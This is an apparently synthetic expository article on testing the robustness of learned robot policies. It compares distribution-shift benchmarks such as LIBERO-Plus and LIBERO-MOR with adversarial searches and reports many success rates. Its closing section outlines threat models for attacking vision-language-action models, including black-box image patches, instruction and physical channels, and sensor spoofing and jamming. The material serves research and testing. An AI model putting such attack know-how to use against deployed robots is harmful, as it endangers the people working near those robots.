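# Distribution-shift tests and adversarial tests of learned robot policies

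## What do the two kinds of robustness test measure?

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's observations, and often a written instruction, into actions. Engineers fit it to data rather than program its behaviour line by line, and it still produces actions in situations the data did not cover. Robustness is the degree to which the policy keeps succeeding in such situations, for example under a different lamp, with the cup ten centimetres further left, with a worn gripper or on a slippery floor.

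Researchers test robustness in two ways. A distribution-shift test changes the conditions without regard to how the policy responds, and measures average performance. An adversarial test uses the policy's responses to search within set limits for conditions that make it fail. The results are easy to confuse because both are usually success rates, often for the same robot doing the same task.

### Learned policies and the closed loop

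In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task by steering the robot through it many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the robot's movements. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reduce the average of a loss $L(\pi(o), a)$ over the recordings, so that the policy's action in each recorded situation $o$ is close to the demonstrator's action $a$. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The robot tries different actions, often in simulation, and a reward formula scores the outcome. Training raises the expected sum of these scores, so it does not optimize for anything the formula omits. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a walking policy trained this way on thousands of simulated robots at once, with a reward that combined terms for tracking, motion, effort, collisions and contact.

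Many recent manipulation policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained further on robot data to output actions. *RT-2* (Google DeepMind, 2023) represents robot actions as text tokens, so the model generates a movement the same way it generates a sentence. Several later VLAs add a separate component that generates the movements. The policy often predicts a chunk of several future actions and carries out some of them before taking in a new observation.

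All these policies run in a closed loop, so each action changes what the policy observes next. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph receives the next one regardless, but a robot that closes its gripper a centimetre too early may knock over a cup. If none of the demonstrations included a toppled cup, the robot's next action is likely to be worse. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that if a cloned policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations its demonstrator met, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1 if errors did not affect later steps, but the upper bound is 10 when they compound.

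That is an upper limit, but errors can grow faster for robots. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when actions are continuous, as joint movements are, execution errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even where the physics damps out disturbances, provided the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. In their simulations, policies did better if they committed to chunks of actions or generated actions by removing noise from a random guess (diffusion policies). With any of these policies, a small error in one output doesn't reliably predict what happens thirty steps later, so robot testers count failed episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, from an initial state to success, failure or time-out.

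Much of this counting happens on LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built its 130 tasks to study how robots learn one task after another, and supplied 50 human demonstrations for each. VLA developers mostly use four suites of ten tasks. Three vary spatial relations, objects or goals, and the fourth consists of longer tasks. The standard protocol runs 50 episodes per task, for a total of 2,000. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, point out that several VLAs now succeed in around 97% of episodes or more. They also built a lookup system with no trained policy, which finds the recorded moments most similar to the present one and blends the actions that followed them. It succeeded in 91.7% of episodes. A high LIBERO score is therefore good evidence of performance under nominal conditions, the unperturbed ones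 in which developers normally train and test, but weak evidence of performance under any others.

### Four measures of failure

Let $x$ stand for everything a tester can vary in an episode: the lamp, the camera, the position of the cup, the friction of the table, the wording of the instruction. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the policy fails under those conditions. It is a probability because two episodes with the same $x$ can end differently, for instance when the policy draws its actions at random from a range it considers good. Three measures follow:

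$$\text{nominal failure} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)]$$

$$\text{shifted failure} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[f(x)]$$

$$\text{worst-case failure} = \max_{x \in S} f(x)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of conditions in training, $Q$ is some other distribution, and $S$ is the set of conditions that the tester allows. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by how often each condition occurs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) drew the same contrast for image classifiers, between average accuracy over a set of corruptions and the lowest accuracy that any perturbation within a small bound can cause.

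Shifted failure depends on $Q$ as well as the policy, so a reported value is hard to interpret without a description of $Q$. For a given policy, worst-case failure depends only on which conditions the tester includes in $S$, not on how common they are. Adding conditions to $S$ can raise worst-case failure but never lower it. If $S$ includes every condition in $Q$, shifted failure cannot exceed worst-case failure, because an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged.

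A fourth measure is the size of the smallest change that causes failure. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. For a robot policy, $f$ is a probability, so the tester must also decide what counts as causing failure, perhaps $f(x)$ above 50%. The tester also needs a common scale for different kinds of change, and there is no obvious way to compare centimetres of camera movement with a dimmer bulb. The measure is easiest to interpret when only one thing varies.

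Average and worst case can disagree completely about which policy is better. Take 1,000 equally likely conditions and two policies.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of failure | Always fails in 5 conditions, never in the other 995 | Fails 5% of the time in every condition |
| Average failure | 0.5% | 5% |
| Worst-case failure | 100% | 5% |

Policy A fails a tenth as often as policy B on average, but twenty times as often in the worst case. The better choice depends on where the robot will work. In a building where A's five bad conditions make up a fifth of all episodes, A fails 20% of the time and B still fails 5%. The two fail equally often when those conditions make up 5% of episodes. If a failure breaks nothing and the robot can try again, B fails twice in a row only 0.25% of the time, assuming its attempts are independent. A still fails 0.5% of the time on average, because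 its second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. However, A's failures occur in five conditions that an engineer could find and fix, or keep the robot away from, while B's are not concentrated in particular conditions.

Some researchers want a measure between the two. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), a policy or classifier need only withstand most perturbations, and the tester sets the share that it may fail. With a tolerance of 1%, A's five conditions drop out and it has no failures, while B still fails 5% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.1%, only one condition drops out and A's failure rate is back at 100%. The argument for this approach is that a few rare events account for much of the amount by which worst-case training reduces ordinary performance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a middle way between average-case training,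 which yields accurate but brittle models, and worst-case training, which yields robust but overcautious ones. If a machine works near people, though, the rare event may injure somebody, so setting the tolerance is partly a judgement about safety.

Policies can rank differently in nominal and shifted conditions, even without an adversarial search. Grachev and colleagues tested nine VLAs on LIBERO and on a sample from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which repeats the LIBERO tasks with changes to camera, appearance, layout, wording and so on. π0-FAST succeeded in 90.6% of the ordinary episodes and the related model π0 in 71.9%, but under the changes π0-FAST succeeded in 25.7% and π0 in 42.9%. The scores were closer in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), where the VLA CogACT trailed another, AVA-VLA, by 94% to 95% in clean conditions but led it by 58.33% to 49.67% in perturbed ones. The one-point difference in clean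 conditions could easily be chance, unlike the 19-point difference between the π0 models in ordinary episodes, which comes from 2,000 episodes per model.

### The same lamp, set at random or by a search

Distribution-shift tests and adversarial tests can both change the same thing, such as the lighting. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) varied the lighting in simulation by drawing brightness values at random from a fixed range. For each factor they studied, they drew 100 new values and reported the drop in average success, which they call the generalization gap. On a physical robot they used bright LED lamps with coloured filters, and success fell from 91.7% to 83.3%. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark uses preset values for the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights and the presence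 of shadows. *Eva-VLA* (2025) describes the illumination with four numbers and uses an optimisation algorithm to choose them to push the policy's actions as far as possible from those of an undisturbed run.

The two kinds of test choose their settings differently. Xie and colleagues would have drawn brightness from the same range for any policy. The Eva-VLA search uses the policy's measured response to each setting to pick the next, so it would have arrived at a different lamp for a different policy. Random draws estimate an average over a stated range, whereas a search gives a lower bound on worst-case failure. The policy does at least this badly somewhere in $S$, and a better search might find something worse. The search does not estimate how often a robot will meet that lamp.

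A worst-case figure also depends on whether the search picks one perturbation for all episodes or a new one for each. Suppose a lamp on the left makes one task fail and a lamp on the right makes another fail. Using one lamp position for both tasks causes 50% failure, while choosing a position for each task causes 100%. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested the more restricted case, with a single pattern of small pixel changes added to every camera image. When computed with full access to the trained policies, the pattern cut average task success by at least 65% across five behaviour-cloning methods.

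Their study assumes an adversary who wants the robot to fail and can alter its camera images. Such a study needs a threat model, a description of what the adversary can see and change. In many other searches, the "adversary" stands for bad luck, as when an engineer tests a policy by looking for a lamp position that makes it fail. This kind of testing has its own literature, on aircraft, cars and other safety-critical machines. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any disturbance that causes a failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure.

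A search for failures doesn't always measure the worst case, because it can also be used to estimate the probability of failure, which is an average. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates this probability and also finds individual failures, including the most likely one. The intent behind a test still matters when interpreting its result. Computer security is the remedy for a pixel pattern that only an intruder in the camera feed could produce, whereas a failure caused by a lamp position that any kitchen might have calls for a better policy.

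### Where the tests came from

Testing on realistic disturbances is the older practice. Speech researchers had public sets of noisy recordings by 2000, and they worried more about street noise and background chatter than about sounds designed to deceive. Computer vision researchers focused more on deceptive inputs in the 2010s, after Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and their colleagues found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could completely change a classifier's answer. Images altered this way became known as adversarial examples.

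*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to apply adversarial perturbations at test time to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in this case policies that played four Atari video games. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to record, cut the score by half or more. Perturbations computed on one policy often worked on another trained separately on the same game. The tests involved no physics and no robot, but they showed that a policy could inherit its neural network's vulnerability to these perturbations.

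Domain randomization aims to prepare a model for changed conditions by training it in simulation under randomly varied physics, sensing and appearance, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomized textures, camera position and the number and placement of lights. Their detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp. Others had already randomized friction and delays to teach a robot to pivot a tool. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the aim as the best average result over many simulated environments, which makes domain randomization the training counterpart of an average-case test. Adversarial training, which uses perturbations chosen to make the current policy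 fail, is the counterpart of a worst-case test. Domain randomization also changes which conditions count as shifted, since red light, for example, is a shift only for a policy that never trained under it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the standard form of the average-case test in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity. They asked developers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test would measure how models handle unfamiliar ones. Robot benchmarks have adopted the fixed severity levels. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) applies them to long household tasks, changing one factor at a time. In its results, a more severe level did not always lower the success rate, so testing only the most severe level can miss the one at which a policy performs worst.

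## What do distribution-shift tests show about a policy?

Most distribution-shift tests start with tasks that the policy already does well and change one thing at a time, to measure how much its success rate falls and which changes lower it most. Nearly all the results below come from simulation, so they don't show whether the same failures occur on physical robots.

### How to build a test

The tester first chooses which kinds of condition, called factors, to vary. For a robot arm, these are usually camera position, lighting, surface textures, object layout, the arm's starting pose, image noise and the wording of the instruction. Some tests also disturb actuation, the process that turns commands into movements, for instance by delaying each command.

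The tester also needs tasks at which the policy normally succeeds, because a policy that already fails in clean conditions can't show much of a drop. *RoboCasa-Shift* first ran 16 household tasks ten times each in unchanged conditions and dropped every task with three successes or fewer. It ran the others ten more times and kept those with at least 12 successes in the 20 runs. Four tasks remained: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. Two other policies had only one and two clean successes in 40 attempts, so the results cover only GR00T N1.5.

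The same developers set three severity levels for each factor before they ran the policy under any changed conditions, so the policy's success did not influence the choice. They rendered 156 starting scenes to check that the settings were valid and had the intended effect. The levels rank the settings within one factor but aren't comparable across factors, so level 2 of blur is not necessarily as severe as level 2 of lighting.

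*LIBERO-Plus* instead grades its 10,030 changed tasks by how policies performed on them. Four models attempted each task. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four solved, level 2 those that exactly three solved, and so on to level 5, which none solved. The average success of those four models therefore falls by 25 percentage points at each level. The developers had also started with 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved. An average over the remaining tasks therefore describes performance under conditions that were hard for 2025 models, rather than under a random sample from the ranges.

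A distribution-shift test should keep the task the same, because if the goal also changes, a failure may only mean that the policy never learned the new task. *LIBERO-MOR* keeps each LIBERO task's goal and automatic success check, even when it makes the instruction vaguer. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a "task" change that gives the robot a different goal in a familiar setting. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows that benchmark's official protocol and averages the results for this change with those for altered objects, positions and wording, so the average reflects both robustness and the ability to perform a new task.

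The tester then pairs each changed episode with a clean one. Both start with the same objects in the same places. They also use the same random seed for the policy, because many policies choose their actions partly at random. *RoboCasa-Shift* confirmed that the policy repeats its actions exactly with a shared seed, but not without one. With the seed fixed, any difference between the two episodes comes from the change.

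Most tests report the success rate in clean conditions, $s_{\text{clean}}$, the rate in changed conditions, $s_{\text{shift}}$, and one or both of these comparisons:

$$\text{drop} = s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{shift}} \qquad\qquad \text{share retained} = \frac{s_{\text{shift}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 73.8% of clean episodes. The drops in the table are in percentage points, each from 80 pairs of episodes.

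| Factor | Setting at levels 1, 2, 3 | Drop at levels 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | 80%, 60%, 40% of normal | 1.2, −2.5, 2.5 |
| Turn of the outside camera | up to 2°, 6°, 10° | 0, 18.8, 13.8 |
| Displacement of the robot's base (standard deviation) | 2 cm and 2°, 5 cm and 5°, 10 cm and 10° | 7.5, 15.0, 26.3 |
| Width of the blur filter | 1, 2, 4 | 18.8, 51.3, 73.8 |

The policy never succeeded at the highest level of blur, and dimming the lights to 40% made almost no difference to the average. The drops do not always grow with severity. A camera turn of up to 10° caused a smaller drop than one of up to 6°. The lighting drops shrank and then grew as severity increased, but all three are too small to distinguish from zero.

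Pairing also shows changes in individual episodes that the average hides. Turning the camera by up to 2° left the success rate unchanged, but among the 80 episodes, four successes became failures and four failures became successes. The four new successes are not evidence that turning the camera helps. In a closed loop, a slightly different first image leads to a slightly different movement, which can change the outcome of a grasp that would have succeeded or failed by a few millimetres.

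Two changes can also lower the success rate equally but make the policy fail at different points in a task. A camera turn of up to 6° and the mildest blur each lowered the success rate by 18.8 points. Of the episodes that succeeded without the change but failed with it, 19.0% failed before completing the first stage of the task under the camera turn, and 36.4% did under the blur. Early failures suggest that the robot cannot find or reach the first object, so an engineer would look for the fault in different places in the two cases.

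### How much success policies lose, and to which changes

*LIBERO-MOR* covers the widest set of factors. It applies 22 kinds of change to 40 LIBERO tasks, each at three severity levels with five random seeds, for a total of 13,200 changed episodes per model, plus 200 clean ones. Ten kinds affect the camera images, four the instruction, three the robot's measurements of its own position (proprioception), three its actions, and two the objects in the scene.

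| Model | Clean success (%) | Changed success (%) | Drop (points) | Share retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 34.3 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 62.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 60.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 35.7 | 62.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 50.2 |

Every model loses between a third and a half of its success rate when conditions change. The ranking changes only among the four models in second to fifth place. These four are within 1.5 points of each other, or three episodes in 200, in clean conditions, but are spread over almost ten points under changed conditions.

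The table also shows why a single measure of loss can mislead. UniVLA has a smaller drop than AVA-VLA but retains a smaller share of its success, because it started from a lower success rate. A buyer who saw only the drop might prefer UniVLA, even though it has the lowest success rate in both columns.

Some changes hurt every model. With part of the image covered, the seven models retain 33% of their clean success on average, and none retains more than 44%. Delayed commands also hurt all seven, and longer delays hurt them more. The effects of other changes vary widely between models. Motion blur leaves UniVLA with 2% of its clean success, while TBD-VLA retains about 68% at all three levels of blur. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduces OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to less than 2% of their clean success, but the other five models retain 60% or more. An overall score for OpenVLA-OFT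 would not reveal this sensitivity to an added clause.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also found that models with similar success rates in clean conditions differed more when conditions changed. It tested four VLAs and two world-action models, which are policies that also learn to predict video or how the world will change. Each model ran the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks three times with different seeds. Clean success ranged only from 96.52% to 98.10%, but average success over six kinds of change, excluding wording, ranged from 70.69% to 85.31%. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the best clean score but ranked fifth of the six models on this average.

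The six models' average success rate was 58.26% when the camera moved, 60.35% when the arm started in a different pose and 95.42% when the lighting changed. Wang and colleagues consider only three of their six reproductions faithful enough for strict comparison, but those three give almost the same averages, about 60% for the camera and 95% for lighting. Moving the camera probably lowers success more than dimming the light because it changes the relation between where a cup appears in the image and where the gripper has to go, while dimmer light leaves that relation intact.

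Experiments in *LIBERO-Plus* support this explanation. OpenVLA-OFT normally receives images from a fixed outside camera and one on the robot's wrist. When the outside camera was moved, the model succeeded in 59.7% of episodes, but a version trained without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%. The wrist camera travels with the gripper, so its view of a nearby object stays useful wherever the outside camera is. The wrist camera also helps to explain why lighting has little effect. Three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes with the outside view blacked out, but almost never succeeded with both views blacked out.

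Newer models do much better on these geometric changes. On the same benchmark, π0 succeeded in 13.8% of episodes with a moved camera and 6.0% with a different starting pose. Its successor, π0.5, succeeded in 70.63% and 75.12%, respectively, in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

A policy can score well under changed conditions because it ignores the input that changed. Most models in *LIBERO-Plus* lost little when a language model reworded the instructions, so *LIBERO-Plus* also tested blank instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite that varies objects. When the instruction asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, with both in the scene, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually still went for the soup. Tests that keep the task fixed cannot reveal this problem, so they need to be paired with tests in which the correct action changes.

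OpenVLA-OFT apparently does use the instruction when the scene alone doesn't identify the task, so the conclusion that these models ignore language goes too far. Rewording the instructions cut its success rate to 53.2% on the suite whose tasks differ in their goals, compared with 99.0% on the object suite. Adding one clause to the instruction made its performance collapse in *LIBERO-MOR*, which also shows that the text affects its actions, though not in a useful way.

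Zhou and colleagues found similar signs of memorization. LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks apart from small differences in where the objects start. When the researchers moved the target object further, OpenVLA and π0 reached for its old position, even when the object was gone. Success for both fell to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 units on the benchmark's scale, while π0.5 could still succeed up to about 0.4. All three models exceed 90% on ordinary LIBERO, but when object positions were changed on the suite that varies goals, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes and the other two in none.

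### Do single changes predict combined ones?

A robot in a real kitchen may encounter a moved camera, evening light and an unfamiliar phrase all at once. Testing every combination of changes is expensive. If each of eight factors can be left unchanged or set to one of three new levels, there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ combinations. Fewer tests would be needed if the results of single changes could predict the results of combined ones.

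Early evidence suggested that changing two factors at once might reduce a policy's success about as much as changing the harder one alone. In 2023, Xie and colleagues built Factor World, a set of 19 simulated tasks with 11 adjustable factors, and tested all 21 pairs of seven factors on three of the tasks. For 16 pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate under the harder factor alone. Results on a physical robot were similar. A new table texture reduced success from 91.7% to 52.8%. Success was 55.6% when they combined the new texture with a new background, and 50.0% when they combined it with new distracting objects. They concluded that researchers could study the factors one by one. Their policies were small or trained on a single robot's data, so the finding applies to an earlier generation of models.

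In *LIBERO-Plus*, by contrast, combining two shifts lowered success more than would be expected if they caused failures independently. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of episodes with a moved camera and in 71.5% with noisy images. With both shifts, success would be about 57% if only the harder one mattered, and about $0.573 \times 0.715 = 41\%$ if the two caused failures independently. The measured rate was 36.7%. Success was below the product of the two individual success rates in all 15 pairs tested, and the interaction was statistically significant at the 5% level in 12 of them.

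Averages for pairs still don't show which episodes fail. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) addressed this with LIBERO-CTRL, a benchmark that tests policies from the same starting states under single and combined changes. They tested six policies, from one with under a million parameters to two with 7.5 billion, along six axes: camera, lighting, robot pose, sensor noise, actuation and wording.

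They measure severity in a common way for every axis except wording. Each adjustable quantity $p_i$ has its own unit $\sigma_i$, such as 3.48° for moving the camera sideways around the scene, and the size of a change is

$$r = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\Delta p_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

The three levels are $r = 2$, 4 and 8. A level-3 camera change could therefore move the camera by 27.9° if it changed only that angle, or combine smaller changes of angle, distance and aim. The units come from physical references where possible. For actuation, the three levels correspond to tracking errors of roughly 10, 20 and 40 mm. For wording, the levels run from replaced words to rewritten sentences.

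At each level, a policy attempts 400 configurations, ten starting states for each of 40 tasks. It attempts every configuration seven times, once under each single change and once under the same six changes together. Let $Y_a(x)$ be 1 if the policy succeeds in configuration $x$ under change $a$ alone and 0 if it fails, and let $Y_{\text{sim}}(x)$ be the result with all six. Writing $S_a$ for the average of $Y_a$ over the $N = 400$ configurations, the three rates of interest are

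$$S_{\text{indep}} = \prod_{a=1}^{6} S_a \qquad S_{\text{conj}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\prod_{a=1}^{6} Y_a(x) \qquad S_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} Y_{\text{sim}}(x)$$

The independence rate $S_{\text{indep}}$ is predicted from the six averages alone. The conjunction rate $S_{\text{conj}}$ is the share of configurations that survive every change when each is applied alone, and the simultaneous rate $S_{\text{sim}}$ is the share that survive all the changes at once.

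Sawada and Kasahara illustrate the three with an invented example of six starting states. Three of the changes each make the policy fail from one starting state, a different one each time, and the other three changes cause no failures.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^3 \times 1^3$ | 0.579 |
| Conjunction | 3 of 6 states survive every single change | 0.500 |
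| Simultaneous | 2 of 6 states survive the combination | 0.333 |

The conjunction rate in this example (0.500) is lower than the independence rate (0.579) because each of the three changes makes the policy fail in a different state. If all three made it fail in the same state, each average would still be 5/6 or 1, but the policy would succeed under every change in five of the six states, and the conjunction rate would be 0.833. The real results are closer to this second pattern, because some configurations are hard and policies fail in them under several changes. For five of the six policies, the conjunction rate exceeded the independence rate at all three levels. The difference for OpenVLA-OFT at the lowest level was 4.6 points.

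The drop in the average from 0.500 to 0.333 is a net loss of one state, which can happen in three ways. Of the three states that succeeded under a single change, one may fail under the combination, two may fail while a state that had failed under a single change now succeeds, or all three may fail while two others succeed. The average falls by the same amount in each case, but one, three or five states change outcome.

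A configuration that survives each change alone and fails under the combination is an emergent failure. One that fails under at least one single change and succeeds under the combination is a compensated success. If $R_e$ and $R_c$ are their shares of all configurations, then

$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}} = R_c - R_e \qquad\qquad \text{share that changes outcome} = R_c + R_e$$

For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle level, 54 of the 400 configurations were emergent failures (13.50%) and 55 were compensated successes (13.75%). The average moved by 0.25 percentage points, although 27.25% of the outcomes changed. The table compares this result with three others and gives 95% confidence intervals for the net change.

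| Policy and level | Emergent failures (%) | Compensated successes (%) | Outcomes changed (%) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, level 2 | 13.50 | 13.75 | 27.25 | +0.25 (−6.00 to +6.51) |
| UniVLA, level 1 | 16.50 | 12.50 | 29.00 | −4.00 (−10.00 to +2.25) |
| π0.5, level 2 | 20.25 | 13.25 | 33.50 | −7.00 (−13.50 to −0.50) |
| VLA-JEPA, level 2 | 22.75 | 11.75 | 34.50 | −11.00 (−19.50 to −2.75) |

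Cancellation is common, but in 10 of the 18 combinations of policy and level, the confidence interval for the net change excludes zero. The clearest warning is VLA-JEPA's result at the mildest level, where 13.0% of episodes failed under the combined changes. Three quarters of those failures happened in configurations that the policy had handled under each change separately, so testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed them.

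Some of these changes in outcome may be due to chance. Three of the policies draw their actions partly at random, so running the same episode twice could turn a success into a failure. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the changed episodes for these three with a new seed, and the rates of emergent failure and compensated success moved by less than three points. The rates are therefore reliable, but chance alone would also produce stable rates, so the repetition does not show that the same configurations fail each time. The result for OpenVLA-OFT is stronger evidence, because that policy does not draw its actions at random. Even so, some of its outcomes may have changed because a grasp was so close to failing that any disturbance would have made it fail, as with the 2° camera turn in *RoboCasa-Shift*. The design also cannot show which of the six changes interact, because it includes no combinations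 of two to five changes.

Testing changes one at a time can give a rough estimate of a policy's average success when the changes are combined. The estimate is usually too high if the tester assumes that only the worst change matters. Single-change tests are a poor guide to which episodes will fail under the combination. If the single-change episodes are paired, the tester can find this out by running each configuration once more with the changes combined.

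### What the scores depend on

In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse of the usual ranking of factors. They trained three VLAs on 80 simulated household tasks for a two-armed robot and tested them under 13 kinds of change. Average success fell by only two points. Rewording the instructions lowered success by six to eight points, new objects and textures had almost no effect, and success rose by three or four points under changes to the images.

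Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of settings. Li and colleagues shifted the image by up to five pixels but never moved the camera, the change that harms performance most in other studies. Their blur filter had a width of 0.5, nominally the same as the mildest of the three defocus levels in *LIBERO-MOR*. Their instructions were demanding, however, and could refer to bread as "the baked item". Their training data also differed, with 200 demonstrations per task, half of them in cluttered scenes, and 20 phrasings of each instruction.

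Clutter in the robot's path lowered the success rates of the same three policies by 9 to 13 points, and the training data again mattered. When Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on 8,000 demonstrations in tidy scenes, it succeeded in 23.8% of cluttered episodes on 12 selected tasks. With 8,000 demonstrations split equally between tidy and cluttered scenes, it succeeded in 50.2%.

Testers also choose what counts as success. In cluttered scenes, π0.5 completed 61% of its tasks across the whole benchmark, but only 48% without a collision. Li and colleagues counted a collision if the robot moved another object by more than a centimetre, turned it by about six degrees or pressed on the furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. In the LIBERO figures above, a run would count as a success even if the robot knocked over a bottle, as long as the right object ended up in the basket.

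Even tests of factors with the same name can measure different things. On the suite that varies goals, π0 succeeded in 44.7% of episodes under the layout changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, some of which only add distracting objects. It succeeded in no episodes under the position changes used by Zhou and colleagues. Wang and colleagues compared two tests of reworded instructions on the same six models. The rank correlation between the tests was 0.60, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. One model came second in one test and fifth in the other.

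A policy's overall score also depends on how much weight each kind of change gets. In *LIBERO-MOR* each kind counts equally, so the ten that affect images make up 45% of the score and the two that affect objects make up 9%. Weights can also decide which policy scores higher, as the results of Wang and colleagues show. GR00T-N1.7 averages 75.12% over the six factors and FastWAM, a world-action model, averages 70.69%. But when the arm starts in a different pose, GR00T-N1.7 succeeds in only 38.40% of episodes and FastWAM in 72.04%. Each factor has a weight of one sixth, about 17%. If changed poses made up more than 26% of the episodes and the other five factors shared the rest equally, FastWAM would have the higher average. Changed poses might well exceed that share in a factory where people often leave the arm in odd positions.

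A test can still be useful without matching any particular kitchen or factory. If the conditions are fixed and public, every policy faces the same ones, and differences between policies are informative even when the absolute numbers do not carry over. *LIBERO-MOR* takes this position. It describes its overall score as a summary of one specified mixture and publishes the separate results so that readers can apply their own weights. A fixed set also allows policies to be compared task by task, which separates them more clearly than two averages from different sets of tasks could. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared policies on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. Among the tasks with a moved camera, one new policy succeeded in 71 where its baseline failed and failed in 9 where the baseline succeeded.

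A fixed test set also lets researchers track progress. The best of the ten models first tested on *LIBERO-Plus* scored 69.6% in 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% for a world-action model, which still had trouble with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene. *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 80.03% for the VLA ABot-M0, which had no additional training for the changed conditions and scored 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO. The paper also cautions that the categories differ in difficulty and composition, so a lower score in one category than in another does not by itself identify a weakness.

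This is a good argument for publishing the conditions, but results from two tests may not be comparable even if both use the same list of conditions. UniVLA has a clean success rate of 79.0% in *LIBERO-MOR* but 93.9% in the tests by Sawada and Kasahara, although both used the same 40 LIBERO tasks. One possible reason is that *LIBERO-MOR* stops every episode after 220 steps, while Sawada and Kasahara allow 520 for the long tasks.

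When test conditions are public, developers can also train for them. *LIBERO-Plus* did so openly, training a policy on more than 20,000 additional episodes whose camera angles differed by 5° from those in the test. The policy's success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Such camera positions are hardly a shift for a policy trained this way, so its score can be compared with another policy's only if both developers disclose their training data.

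## How does an adversarial test look for failures?

An adversarial test has no fixed list of conditions for developers to train on. Its result depends on what the search is allowed to change and how well it finds failures. Researchers specify the allowed changes in a threat model, but readers can judge the search only by comparing it with other searches.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the adversary's access to the policy. With full access, the adversary can read the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and calculate how any change to the input alters the output. With query access, the adversary can only submit inputs and record the results. In *AdvNav* (2026), which tests navigation agents that follow written directions, the adversary sees how likely the agent is to choose each possible move and how well it did on the whole route. An adversary with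 neither kind of access may still have a similar model. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), Pang, Feng and colleagues computed image patches using only the public vision-language model from which developers had built the VLA under test. Researchers call full access "white-box", but they use "black-box" both for query access and for access to a similar model only, so the label "black-box" alone doesn't show whether the search ran the policy under test.

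The channel is the input or condition that the adversary can change. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, groups attacks on VLAs by whether they change the instruction, the visual or digital input, or the physical environment, including objects in view and lighting. Other channels bypass the camera. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2017 method in which a second policy learns to apply disturbances, such as forces, that lower the first policy's reward. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists spoofing, which feeds a sensor false signals, and jamming, which drowns out the true ones.

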